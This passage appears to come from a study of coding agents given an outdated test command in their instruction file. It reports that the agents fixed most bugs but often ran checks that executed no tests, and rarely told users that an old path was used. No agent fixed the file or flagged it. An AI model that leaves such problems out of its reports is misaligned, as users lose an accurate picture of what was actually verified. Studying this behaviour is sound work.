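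The agents fixed nearly all the bugs whichever version they received. But with the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 7.8 tool calls per task instead of 5.8. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests, although the software reported that the command had succeeded. Correcting the line stopped the agents from using the old path. Deleting it was less effective, because the agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs with the procedure.

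Only 21 of the 133 runs in which an agent used an old path ended with a message that mentioned the problem, so users would rarely have learned of it. The task was to fix a bug, not to maintain the instructions, and no agent corrected the file or suggested that the user do so. The next session would therefore start with the same outdated line.
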